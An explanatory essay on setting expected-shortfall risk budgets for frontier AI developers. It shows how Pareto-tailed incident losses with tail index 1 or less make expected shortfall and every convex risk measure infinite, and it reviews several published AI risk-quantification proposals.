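# Expected-shortfall risk budgets for frontier AI when incident losses may have an infinite mean

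## What do a risk budget, expected shortfall and a Pareto tail mean?

A risk budget is a maximum for some measure of risk, which a regulator or company may divide among the activities that create the risk. Banks have long used such limits, and some researchers now propose them for AI. *CENTRY* (2026), for instance, limits the risk that each component of an AI system may contribute. A regulator could state such a limit in terms of expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Expected shortfall exists only when the average loss over all cases is finite.

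Suppose a regulator wants to limit the harm that the systems of one frontier AI developer (a company building the most capable general-purpose models) may cause each year. She first has to choose a scale and decide whose losses count. If she chooses dollars and counts the harm to everyone except the developer, the loss for a coming year is a single uncertain number. To set her budget, she has to specify which probability distributions of that number she will accept.

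### A year of incidents

Frequency is the expected number of incidents per year, and severity is the size of the loss from a single incident. Separating them helps because a change in technology can lower one and raise the other. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives the example of a logistics company that hands its warehouse picking to AI-driven robots. Average errors may fall while a new, small chance of catastrophic failure appears.

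Actuaries commonly join the two in the compound Poisson model. The number of incidents in a year, N, follows a Poisson distribution whose mean λ is the frequency. Each incident draws its severity X from one common distribution, independently of the other incidents and of N. The year's loss is the sum

L = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N,

and L is zero in a year without incidents. With λ = 2, about 14 years in a hundred pass without an incident and about 5 in a hundred bring five or more. The average yearly loss equals λ times the average severity.

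For the heavy-tailed severities relevant to catastrophes, a second relation holds approximately when x is large: P(L > x) ≈ λ × P(X > x). A ruinous year almost always results from one ruinous incident rather than several moderate ones. So a developer who halves the frequency of incidents roughly halves the chance of a ruinous year but does not change the shape of the tail.

The Poisson model's weakest assumption is that incidents are independent. Thousands of customers may run the same AI system, and one flaw can then hit all of them in the same week. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) attributes the tail of the total loss across a fleet of AI agents to this kind of correlation. A modeller can keep the Poisson model by counting the whole cluster as one incident, but the severity distribution then has a heavier tail.

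### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk (VaR) at level p is the smallest amount that the loss stays within with probability at least p:

VaR(p) = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ p.

Expected shortfall (ES) at level p is the average of the values at risk at all levels beyond p:

ES(p) = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from p to 1.

Suppose a simulation of twenty years gives these yearly losses, in millions of dollars, from smallest to largest: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 11, 14, 18, 22, 30, 60, 400. Eighteen of the twenty years, or 90 per cent, have a loss of 30 or less, so the 90% VaR is $30 million. The 90% ES is the average loss in the worst 10 per cent of years, which here is the average of 60 and 400, or $230 million. If the largest loss were 4,000 instead of 400, VaR would still be $30 million, but ES would rise to $2,030 million.

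The same thing can happen with an AI system's controls. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* examines an agent whose rare catastrophic action costs about $80,000 and cannot be undone. The agent's controls can pass a $2,500 limit on the 99% VaR of the loss, yet they fail the same limit on the 99% ES. The paper puts the rate at about 660 catastrophic actions in a million sessions, far below one in a hundred, so the 99% VaR does not reflect their cost. The 99% ES averages the loss over the worst 10,000 of those million sessions, so these actions alone contribute about $5,280 to it (660 × $80,000 ÷ 10,000).

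Several groups of mathematicians gave expected shortfall its present form around 2000, under several names. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) calls it conditional value-at-risk, usually shortened to CVaR, and lists "Mean Excess Loss", "Mean Shortfall" and "Tail VaR" as synonyms. The paper also gives a way to compute the measure without first knowing the VaR. For q listed losses and a trial amount a, the method adds up the excess of each loss over a, divides the total by q(1 − p), and adds a. The CVaR is the smallest result over all choices of a. In the original list, a = 30 gives excesses of 30 and 370, which add to 400; dividing by 2 and adding 30 gives 230 again.

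Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved that expected shortfall and CVaR are the same object. Their definition also handles losses that come in discrete amounts, as incident losses do. At the 92.5% level, the worst 7.5% of a list of twenty years is one and a half years. Expected shortfall therefore counts all of the worst year's $400 million loss and half of the next year's $60 million, which gives (400 + 30)/1.5, or about $287 million. An older measure, tail conditional expectation, averages every loss at or above the VaR and would still give $230 million. Acerbi and Tasche's measure never jumps when the level changes slightly.

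### Why bank regulators changed measures

There are two objections to VaR. The first, as the list of twenty losses showed, is that VaR doesn't measure how bad the losses beyond it are. The second concerns adding risks together.

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) set out four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called a measure coherent if it had all four. If one position never loses more than another, its measured risk should be no greater (monotonicity). Doubling a position should double its risk (positive homogeneity), and adding a guaranteed loss of $1 million should add $1 million to the risk (translation). The risk of two positions together should be no more than the sum of their separate risks (subadditivity).

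VaR fails the last one, because the VaR of two risks together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose two developers each independently have a 4 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion loss in a year, and otherwise cause no loss. Each has a 95% VaR of zero. The chance that at least one of them causes the loss is 7.8 per cent, so their combined 95% VaR is $1 billion. By contrast, each developer's 95% expected shortfall (ES) is $800 million, and their combined ES is about $1,030 million, well under the $1,600 million sum.

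If a regulator divides an ES budget among ten developers and each keeps within its share, subadditivity guarantees that the industry keeps within the total. A VaR budget does not guarantee this. In a talk also titled *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Heath made the same complaint about banks, arguing that VaR can discourage diversification and does not let a firm allocate risk limits among its activities.

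After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, first proposed replacing VaR in May 2012, in its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012). It confirmed the choice in a second paper, *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), where it criticized VaR for failing to capture "tail risk" and for giving banks an incentive to take on such risk. The Committee replaced a 99% VaR with a 97.5% ES on the ground that the two capture a broadly similar amount of risk. For a normal distribution they are nearly equal, with the VaR 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and the ES 2.34, but they differ more when the tail is heavier.

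The Basel Committee also expected expected shortfall to be more stable and often less sensitive to extreme outliers. That may be true for trading desks with long daily price histories, but it would not hold for the list of twenty losses, where the result depended on a single year.

The Basel Committee still prescribes expected shortfall at the 97.5% level in *Internal models approach*, the chapter of its current framework on banks' own risk models. The Swiss Solvency Test applies expected shortfall to insurers (*Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness*, 2025). Fewer banks run their own models than the rule's prominence suggests. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reports that BMO and UBS, two banks already under the new regime, chose the standardised approach, in which the regulator supplies the formula. Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB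 revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, reports that risk managers expect a planned reform to increase the use of internal models only slightly.

One Basel Committee rule for banks is closely relevant to AI. When the price data on a source of risk are too poor to model, a bank must leave that risk out of its expected-shortfall model and hold capital against a stress scenario instead. If the bank cannot produce a scenario its supervisor accepts, it must use the maximum possible loss.

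### Pareto tails and their exponents

How far expected shortfall lies above VaR depends on the tail of the distribution, the part that describes very large losses. In a Pareto tail the chance of exceeding a size x falls as a power of x. In the simplest case, with a smallest loss m,

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α for x above m.

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. When α = 2, losses ten times as large are a hundred times as rare. When α = 1 they are ten times as rare, and when α = 0.5 they are only about three times as rare. The mean is finite only when α is above 1.

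Two other numbers describe the same tail, and authors do not always make plain which one they are reporting. Many papers on power laws give the exponent of the probability density, the curve whose area gives probabilities. For the Pareto distribution the density is proportional to x^−(α+1), so the density exponent is α + 1, and these papers often call it α too. Statisticians of extremes prefer the generalised Pareto distribution, which they fit to the losses above a high threshold u:

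P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. For large y and positive ξ, the expression falls as y to the power −1/ξ, so ξ equals 1/α. Perrier applies this generalised Pareto distribution to AI. With a small probability ε, a draw from the distribution, with positive ξ, replaces an ordinary delay or cost. Experts choose ε and ξ until data arrive.

The conversions are short:

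α = density exponent − 1 = 1/ξ.

The mean is finite when α is above 1 or, equivalently, when the density exponent is above 2 or ξ is below 1. The table shows two estimates from Daouia and Stupfler (2025), in *Risk measures beyond quantiles*, alongside a borderline case and an invented one with a heavier tail.

| Losses | Tail index α | Density exponent | Shape parameter ξ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
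| US tornadoes, losses above $15 million | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.57 | finite |
| Storms in China | 1.41 | 2.41 | 0.71 | finite |
| Borderline case | 1 | 2 | 1 | infinite |
| Invented heavier case | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.25 | infinite |

A reader who confuses one parameter with another can mistake a finite mean for an infinite one, or the reverse. Daouia and Stupfler call ξ the "tail index" and report 0.71 for the dollar losses from 166 storms in China. Anyone who reads that as α will conclude that the mean is infinite, when the estimate implies a finite one. The opposite error is more dangerous for a regulator. In the last row, the density exponent of 1.8 and the shape parameter of 1.25 are both above 1, so a reader who mistakes either for α will conclude that an infinite mean is finite. The symbol α can also mislead, since Perrier uses it for the confidence level and Acerbi and Tasche use it for the probability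 of the worst cases.

### What an infinite mean is

Losses can have an infinite mean even if every loss is finite. Suppose half of all incidents cost $1 million, a quarter cost $2 million, an eighth cost $4 million, and so on, with each cost double the previous one and half as likely. The mean is the sum of each cost multiplied by its probability. The $1 million incidents add half a million dollars to this sum, the $2 million incidents add another half million, and so does every larger size, so the sum grows without limit. The tail of this distribution shrinks at the same rate as a Pareto tail with index 1.

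When independent losses have a finite mean, their average approaches a fixed value as the record of incidents grows. With a Pareto tail and α = 0.8, the mean is infinite and the typical average keeps growing, roughly as the fourth root of the number of incidents, so a record sixteen times as long tends to show an average twice as high. For long stretches the average drifts downward and seems to have steadied, until one new loss outweighs many of the earlier ones combined and pushes it up again.

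Quantiles, including VaR, are finite even when the mean is infinite. If the smallest loss is $1 million and α = 0.8, 99% of incidents cost less than about $316 million. A low incident frequency does not make the mean finite. The average yearly loss is the frequency λ times the average severity, so if severity has an infinite mean, the yearly loss does too, whether incidents happen weekly or once in a thousand years.

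Acerbi and Tasche assume a finite expected loss before they define expected shortfall, and *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* (2026) makes the same assumption. But an estimate calculated from data is finite even when the assumption is false. A developer could average the losses from the worst two years out of twenty and report a finite number to a regulator each year. If losses from AI catastrophes have a tail index of 1 or less, their mean is infinite, and the question is whether a budget stated in expected shortfall is still meaningful.

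## Who would limit AI risk this way, and what do they assume about the mean?

Several researchers have proposed ways to quantify AI risk, and some would use the resulting number to set a limit. Most use the average loss rather than expected shortfall (ES). Both measures require a finite mean, because a loss with an infinite mean also has an infinite ES.

### Budgets for the average loss

In *CENTRY*, Bonny Banerjee and Geetha Raju define AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm from an AI system's behaviour. Their loss scale reflects the type and severity of the harm, the number of people and systems it could affect, and how quickly it could spread. They assume without argument that this loss has a "finite expectation".

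They then divide the expected loss, R, among the system's datasets, hardware and models. Each part has its own budget, and the total must satisfy

R ≤ B(data) + B(hardware) + B(models).

Suppose the three budgets are $3 million, $2 million and $5 million a year, and the estimated risks are $4 million, $1 million and $4 million. The estimates total $9 million, which is within the overall budget of $10 million. But the datasets' $4 million risk exceeds their $3 million budget, so the system still needs correction, for instance by changing the data it may use. Banerjee and Raju also cap the probability that any part will exceed its budget over a stated period.

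Under that cap, the quantity that must stay within the budget is a share of an expected loss. If the mean is infinite, no system can meet any finite budget, however rarely it causes incidents. A limit on value at risk (VaR), which the cap resembles, would not have this problem.

A regulator who used *CENTRY* might never notice this. The monitoring software cannot observe R or the distribution of losses. It infers hidden risk levels from what the AI system does, represents them with normal distributions, and converts them into ratings, which are finite whatever the true losses are. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the ratings have practical meaning only after someone specifies the harm and sets acceptable budgets. Whoever does that has to decide whether the average harm is finite.

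Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, splits the average differently. He proposes a procedure for deciding whether to deploy an AI model together with its tools, permissions and safeguards. He has tried it only on an invented example, an AI agent that issues refunds, and says that no part of it has empirical validation. For one kind of failure, the procedure uses the identity

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm.

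Testing can bound the first factor. At 95% confidence, 2,995 independent trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. If every failure caused harm and the average harm cost $1 million, the expected loss would be below $1,000 per transaction. But if the average harm is infinite, any failure rate above zero makes the expected loss infinite, so no number of failure-free trials can bound it.

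Srivastava states that the expectations must exist, and that they must be finite when a user adds up losses from several sources. He also requires users to record either an upper bound on the remaining risk or an explicit abstention, rather than treat that risk as zero by default. If the average severity is infinite, only the abstention would be honest.

### An assumption that excludes every Pareto tail

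In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) try to estimate losses from AI catastrophes that have not happened. One group writes detailed scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each, much as US insurers already do for invented terrorist attacks. The result is again an average, because the method multiplies the estimated frequency of each hazard, observed or imagined, by its estimated average severity and adds up the results. The paper also uses the term "red line event" for a catastrophe bad enough, in expected value, for a regulator to ban AI or postpone its use, which is in effect a limit on expected loss.

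Behind the procedure is a model in which losses arrive in sudden jumps:

position at time t = steady trend + small random fluctuations − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N).

The sum in brackets is the compound Poisson loss that actuaries use. N is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the severity of one of them. Carpenter and colleagues make only two assumptions about the distribution of Z. The first is that its mean is finite. The second is that its moments (the averages of Z, Z², Z³ and so on) come from a moment-generating function,

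M(s) = the average of e^(sZ).

The slope of M at s = 0 is the mean of Z, and the second derivative there is the mean of Z². Together they give the variance of Z. The proofs in the paper's appendix use both derivatives.

The second assumption may look like a technicality, but it is far stronger than the first. In its usual form, it requires M(s) to be finite for some s above zero. The losses above any size x contribute at least e^(sx) × P(Z > x) to that average, so

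P(Z > x) ≤ M(s) × e^(−sx).

The chance of a large loss must therefore fall at least exponentially with its size. A Pareto tail falls much more slowly, as a power of the size.

If losses follow a Pareto distribution with tail index α = 2 and a minimum of $1 million, one loss in 10,000 exceeds $100 million. With losses counted in millions and s = 0.1, these losses add at least 2.2 to M(s), because e^10 is about 22,000. One loss in 40,000 exceeds $200 million, and e^20 is about 485 million, so these add at least 12,000. The contributions keep growing as losses get larger, so M(s) is infinite. A smaller s or a larger α delays the growth but doesn't stop it. The assumption therefore excludes all Pareto tails, including those with a finite mean, such as the ones Daouia and Stupfler analysed for Chinese storms and US tornadoes.

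Yet Carpenter and colleagues write that "catastrophe distributions with massive extrema" fit their framework. That is true of Lévy processes, the broad family to which their model belongs, because their jumps can follow any distribution, but the claim no longer holds once the moment-generating function is added.

Part of the analysis would hold without that function. Average yearly loss equals frequency times average severity whenever the mean is finite, which is enough for the paper's first result, that an analyst who overlooks imagined catastrophes underestimates the expected loss. The second result compares the variances of two analysts' estimates, so it needs a finite variance, which a Pareto tail has only when α is above 2. The estimated α is below 2 for both the storms (1.41) and the tornadoes (1.75).

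The paper gives little reason to expect thin tails in AI losses. It lists four kinds of catastrophe, including attacks on energy systems and the release of new pathogens, and says that each may have its own loss distribution, "whose moments, variances, and tail properties are unknown". The underwriters' answers would not settle whether the tails are thin either, because each underwriter gives a finite cost for each scenario, so the average is finite even if the true mean is infinite.

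Carpenter and colleagues warn regulators against assigning an infinite or massive loss to a single imagined event, such as the end of the world, because that event could then outweigh every benefit of AI. But following this advice does not guarantee a finite mean, because the mean can be infinite even when every possible loss is finite.

### Proposals that use expected shortfall

Perrier calculates ES directly, for a simulated logistics company that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. The loss is the total cost or delay, in unspecified units. In one version of the simulation, which allows the stages to be correlated, he obtained these results:

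| Stages run by AI | Mean | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.97 | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| Picking only | 10.86 | 37.78 | 44.82 |
| All three | 11.83 | 30.58 | 63.09 |

Running every stage with AI gives the lowest VaR and the highest ES. A company minimising VaR would therefore automate everything, while one minimising ES would automate only the picking. This conflict disappears in a second version of the model, where the company moves between states such as normal operation and major failure, and both measures rise as AI takes over more stages.

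The ES column is meaningful only if the losses have a finite mean, and Perrier does not show that they do. In both AI rows, a small share of picking times comes from a Pareto distribution whose tail index he does not state. His general method uses a generalised Pareto tail and requires only that the shape parameter ξ be above zero, so a user could choose ξ = 1.25, which gives an infinite mean.

Making extreme cases rare does not make the mean finite, and neither does a low incident frequency. If the heavy tail has an infinite mean, so do the losses as a whole, even if only one in a million comes from that tail. If the Pareto index in Perrier's simulation is 1 or less, the true ES in both AI rows is infinite and the comparison between them is meaningless. The simulation would still produce a finite ES, but the figure would depend on the number of runs and the largest loss drawn. Requiring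 ξ to be below 1 would make the ES finite, though the user would then need evidence that real losses meet the requirement.

Srivastava's procedure allows VaR or ES only where "a defensible loss distribution exists". Otherwise the user describes a severe but plausible scenario, lists its assumptions and estimates the loss, but need not give a probability. A system that could do severe or irreversible harm needs at least one such scenario before the procedure permits full deployment. Bank regulators have a similar rule for risks whose price data are too poor to model.

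This safeguard covers the lack of a defensible loss distribution but not an infinite mean. Suppose a large and reliable record of incidents showed a Pareto tail with an index of 0.8. The distribution would be defensible and its VaR would be usable, but its ES would be infinite. The procedure treats the two measures alike, so a regulator who adopted it would need a separate check that the mean is finite. A smaller problem is that Srivastava defines ES as the average of all losses at or above the VaR. This is the older tail conditional expectation, which can differ from ES when losses come in discrete amounts.

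### Limits on the chance of a large loss

A regulator can also limit risk without calculating an average. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses limits on the likelihood of a harm of a given size. One example is a rule that an AI system must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. This rule does not need a finite mean, because the probability of exceeding a fixed amount is defined for every tail index.

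Other industries have long used limits of this kind. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Limits for disasters that kill many people at once vary much more. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

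Some risk thresholds, however, do require a finite mean. Koessler and colleagues count an expected value, such as the expected number of deaths, as a possible threshold. They see an advantage in common units because a regulator could then hold cyber risks and biological risks to the same standard. For dangers that existed before AI, they would usually limit the increase that AI causes rather than the total risk. But if cyberattacks had infinite expected damage both with and without AI, the increase in expected damage would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. An increase in the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack, say from 2 to 3 per cent, would still be well defined.

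Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, for example in helping someone acquire a biological weapon, at which a company must add safeguards. They did not want risk thresholds alone to decide whether a company may release a model, because they considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable and worried that strict thresholds would encourage companies to produce artificially low ones. An ES budget would be especially exposed to this second problem, since the estimate can depend heavily on assumptions about losses larger than any on record.

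Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reported that capability thresholds were still the usual practice among frontier developers. The paper mentions VaR and CVaR (another name for ES) as measures that general risk management can derive from a probability distribution, but it finds only limited research on risk measures for frontier AI. A limit on ES would therefore depart from what developers mostly do, and for now it is better described as a proposal.

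European rules allow such a limit but do not require it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers express a risk as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. One of its examples pairs a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros, which requires no average. The code also calls for a safety margin when developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for errors in the assessment. Such a margin could compensate for an ES estimate that is too low, if the true ES is finite.

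## Why does expected shortfall stop existing when the tail index is 1 or less?

Expected shortfall (ES) is an average of values at risk (VaR), so the place to start is the VaR of a single incident. Let X be the dollar loss that an incident causes to everyone except the developer, and suppose it follows a Pareto distribution with smallest loss m and tail index α. The chance that X exceeds x is (m/x)^α. VaR at level p is the loss at which this chance has fallen to 1 − p. Setting the two equal and solving for x gives

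VaR(p) = m × (1 − p)^(−1/α).

The VaR formula gives a finite number for every α above zero. With m = $1 billion and α = 1, the 99% VaR is $1 billion divided by 0.01, or $100 billion. A loss of this kind can have a simple origin. Chen and Wang (2024) point out in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that dividing 1 by a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives a quantity with an infinite mean. This quantity follows a Pareto distribution with m = 1 and α = 1.

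### Averaging the values at risk

ES at level p averages VaR over all levels from p to 1. Writing v for the chance of exceeding each VaR, so that v = 1 minus the level, turns the average into

ES(p) = m/(1 − p) × ∫ v^(−1/α) dv, with v running from 0 to 1 − p.

As v approaches zero, the curve v^(−1/α) rises without limit. The area under it can still be finite if the curve rises slowly enough, and that depends on α. When α is above 1, the area is (1 − p)^(1 − 1/α) divided by (1 − 1/α), and the formula simplifies to

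ES(p) = VaR(p) × α/(α − 1).

When α = 1, the curve is 1/v. The area under it between a small number ε and 1 − p is the natural logarithm of (1 − p)/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks toward 0. When α is below 1, the area grows faster, as a power of 1/ε. In both cases the integral diverges, so there is no finite average.

The table applies the two formulas to an incident with a smallest loss of $1 billion, at the 99% level.

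| Tail index α | VaR ($ billion) | Multiplier α/(α − 1) | ES ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 21.5 | 3 | 65 |
| 1.1 | 66 | 11 | 724 |
| 1.01 | 96 | 101 | 9,650 |
| 1 | 100 | none | infinite |
| 0.9 | 167 | none | infinite |

VaR is continuous at α = 1. As α falls from 1.1 to 1.01, VaR rises by less than half, while ES becomes more than thirteen times as large.

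Adding up the integral in stages makes the divergence easier to see. The next table shows how much of the 99% ES comes from incidents up to a given rarity, in billions of dollars.

| Tail index α | Up to 1 in 10,000 | Up to 1 in a million | Up to 1 in 100 million | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 51 | 62 | 64 | 65 |
| 1.1 | 248 | 410 | 518 | 724 |
| 1 | 461 | 921 | 1,382 | infinite |
| 0.9 | 1,003 | 2,676 | 5,467 | infinite |

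At α = 1.5, the total has nearly converged once incidents as rare as one in a million are included. At α = 1, each further hundredfold step in rarity adds the same $461 billion, and at α = 0.9 each step adds more than the one before. The total does converge at α = 1.1, but 43 per cent of the ES comes from incidents rarer than one in a million, each costing more than $285 trillion, over twice the world's yearly output. A finite ES can therefore still come largely from losses that nobody could ever record.

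Real losses rarely follow an exact Pareto distribution. Chen and Wang define the broader class of power laws by

P(X > x) = L(x)/x^α,

where L is a factor that changes very slowly with x, such as a logarithm. This factor makes no difference when α is above or below 1, but it can decide the matter when α is exactly 1. A tail that falls as 1/x has an infinite mean, whereas one that falls as 1/(x × (ln x)²) has a finite mean.

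### Changing the confidence level

A regulator faced with an infinite 99% ES might try a less extreme level, such as 90% or even 50%. This cannot work. The mean of any loss is the average of its VaR over all levels from 0 to 1, and splitting that average at p gives

mean = (contribution from levels below p) + (1 − p) × ES(p).

If losses cannot be negative, the quantiles below p contribute at most p × VaR(p), a finite amount, to the mean. ES is therefore infinite at every level if the mean is infinite, and finite at every level if the mean is finite. This holds for any distribution of non-negative losses, not only the Pareto.

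Rockafellar and Uryasev's method of calculating ES also fails when the mean is infinite, because the average excess over every trial amount is then infinite.

### From one incident to a year

A budget would normally limit the total loss from a year of incidents. In the compound Poisson model, the yearly loss has the same tail index as the loss from a single incident, so its expected shortfall also stops existing when that index is 1 or less.

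If the loss from a single incident has an infinite mean, so does the total loss for the year, even if the incidents are not independent. This is because in a year with at least one incident, the total is at least as large as the first incident's loss.

When α is 1 or less, a year with many incidents does not average out the extremes, as it would for a car insurer. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024) proved in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* that the total of N separate Pareto losses, each with α of 1 or less, is at least as likely to exceed any given amount as N times a single loss. This holds even when N is random, as it is in the compound Poisson model.

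For example, when m = $1 billion and α = 1, twice a single loss has a 2 per cent chance of exceeding $100 billion, and the sum of two separate losses has a 2.09 per cent chance. When α = 3, the chances are about eight in a million and two in a million, so the risk is much lower with separate incidents. Chen and colleagues conclude that the basic principle of insurance fails for losses with tails as heavy as those in the α = 1 case.

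The total loss also has a tail as heavy as the heaviest among its hazards. Suppose the regulator divides a developer's yearly loss into harm from cyberattacks, biological weapons and financial disruption. The total is always at least as large as the biological part. If that part has an infinite mean, the ES of the total is infinite, however well the developer controls the other two.

Banks ran into this problem with operational losses, such as those from fraud, failed systems and lawsuits. Chen and Wang report that Moscadelli (2004) estimated a tail index below 1 for six of eight business lines, though only two of the six were significantly below 1. A single line with a tail index below 1 would make the whole bank's ES infinite. *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, by Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, examines what this means for the loss distribution approach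 (LDA), in which a bank models how often losses occur and how large they are, then combines the two into a total.

Subadditivity still holds here but does not help, because the ES of the total and the sum of the separate ES figures are both infinite. A regulator could stop adding the hazards together, keep ES budgets for those whose losses have a finite mean, and find another kind of limit for the rest. The same applies to developers. If one of ten has an infinite ES, the industry exceeds any total budget, whatever the other nine do.

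### What the regulator loses

Suppose developer A causes one incident a year on average and developer B one every ten years. Both have m = $1 billion and α = 0.9. A causes a yearly loss above $100 billion in roughly one year in 60, and B in roughly one year in 630. Most people would want a risk measure to distinguish them, but both have an infinite ES, so both exceed any finite budget, whether it is $1 billion or $100 trillion.

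If A improves its safeguards until its incidents are as rare as B's, its ES stays infinite. If α were 1.5, the same tenfold cut in frequency would lower the yearly 99% ES by nearly four-fifths. A's ES would also stay infinite if it halved the cost of every incident, because that halves m but leaves α unchanged. Under an ES budget, such a developer would get no credit for safety work that most regulators would want to encourage.

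Ranking developers by ES would also commit the regulator to odd preferences. A developer certain to cause $10 trillion of harm every year has an ES of $10 trillion. Another developer with a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of an incident whose losses have tail index α = 0.9 has an infinite ES, and so counts as worse. The same difficulty appears in the St Petersburg paradox, which concerns a lottery whose prizes double as their probabilities halve. The lottery's expected payoff is infinite, but Chen and Wang note that few people would pay more than $20 to play.

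Chen and colleagues formalize this inability to rank losses. They call a risk measure mildly monotone if it never scores a smaller loss as worse and gives a strictly lower score to a loss that is always smaller. VaR has this property for all losses, but ES has it only for losses with a finite mean. When two losses both have an infinite mean, ES ranks them as equally risky, even if one is always smaller.

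We can still rank the two developers because, whatever loss threshold we choose, A is more likely than B to cause a yearly loss above it. Statisticians call this relation stochastic order, and it doesn't require an average. It cannot rank two developers if one is more likely to cause moderate losses and the other is more likely to cause enormous ones.

Chen and Wang suggest a way to compare some infinite-mean losses despite such crossings. They adapt their "overtaking criterion" from the economics of saving and investment. It subtracts one loss's VaR from the other's at each level and adds up the differences. In the simplest version, which treats every extra dollar alike, B ranks ahead of A.

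The criterion is less convincing when the tail indices differ. Suppose developer C's incidents are a thousand times rarer than A's but have α = 0.8. For any threshold below about 10^39 dollars, C is less likely than A to cause a loss above it. The criterion still ranks C as worse, entirely because of losses beyond that point, even though the world's yearly output is only about 10^14 dollars. Even where the ranking is sensible, it doesn't give a regulator a number to compare with a budget.

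Either a ceiling on the loss or a safeguard that raises the tail index above 1 would make ES finite. Raising the index is demanding because the share of incidents prevented must keep rising with their size. To raise α from 0.9 to 1.2 in this example, a safeguard would have to prevent half of the incidents above $10 billion, three-quarters of those above $100 billion and seven-eighths of those above $1 trillion. A safeguard that prevented 99 per cent of incidents of every size would not change the index.

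Expected shortfall is very sensitive to α when α is just above 1. A developer who persuades the regulator that α is 1.1 rather than 1.01 lowers its calculated 99% ES by about 92 per cent. If α stayed at 1.01, the developer would have to eliminate more than nine in ten of its incidents to achieve the same reduction. Since α is hard to estimate, a developer close to the threshold may find it cheaper to argue for a higher estimate than to prevent incidents.

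### Why another coherent measure would not help

The same difficulty affects every convex risk measure that depends only on the probabilities of losses, so the regulator can't avoid it by replacing ES with another such measure. A measure is convex if the risk of a weighted average of positions is no greater than the same weighted average of their risks. All coherent measures, including ES, are convex.

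A small example shows why. Suppose there are four equally likely outcomes for the year, with losses of 0, 0, 2 and 10, in billions of dollars. The mean is 3. Now shift the losses round so that each outcome takes the loss of the next one, and repeat until there are four versions:

- 0, 0, 2, 10
- 0, 2, 10, 0
- 2, 10, 0, 0
- 10, 0, 0, 2

All four have the same probabilities and so the same measured risk, R. A position holding a quarter of each loses exactly 3 in every outcome, so its risk is 3. By convexity this cannot exceed R, so the measured risk is at least as large as the mean.

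The same reasoning works for any loss with an upper limit. If a loss has no upper limit, we can count only its first c dollars. The risk of the full loss is at least the risk of the counted part, which is at least that part's mean. If the full loss has an infinite mean, the counted part's mean grows without limit as c rises, so no finite number can represent the risk of the full loss. Chen and Wang therefore warn that convex risk measures are not useful for infinite-mean losses.

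Mathematicians have reached this boundary in several ways. *The Canonical Model Space for Law-invariant Convex Risk Measures is L1* (Filipović and Svindland, 2008) shows that a risk measure defined only for losses with an upper and lower limit extends in exactly one way to all losses with a finite mean, provided the measure is convex, depends only on probabilities and meets a technical continuity condition. Filipović and Svindland consider L1, the set of losses with a finite mean, the natural domain for these measures.

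Delbaen (2009), in *Risk Measures for Non-Integrable Random Variables*, asked which collections of losses can have finite risk throughout. He considered collections where membership depends only on a loss's probabilities. If a loss belongs to such a collection, so does every loss of smaller size. He proved that if a risk measure is finite on the whole collection, every loss in it has a finite mean. His example is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a tail index of 1 on both sides. If such a collection includes Cauchy losses, any risk measure on it must be infinite for some of its losses.

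A regulator cannot guarantee a finite value by switching to a coherent measure that depends on more than the size and probability of losses, such as one that treats a biological disaster as worse than an equally likely and equally costly cyberattack. Delbaen (2000), in *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces*, proved that no coherent measure can give a finite value to every possible loss. The theorem assumes only that one can divide the possible outcomes into events of ever smaller probability, as any model with continuous losses allows.

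Delbaen notes that his theorem indirectly proves that VaR, which is always finite, cannot be subadditive. A regulator who wants a measure that is finite for every loss must therefore give up the guarantee that the industry stays within its total whenever each developer stays within its share.

Delbaen's solution was to let the risk measure equal plus infinity. In finance, a coherent measure gives the amount of capital a firm must add to make its position acceptable, so an infinite value means that no amount would be enough. He compares it to a risk that nobody can insure. For an AI developer, it would mean that no compensation fund could be large enough to bring its risk within the budget.

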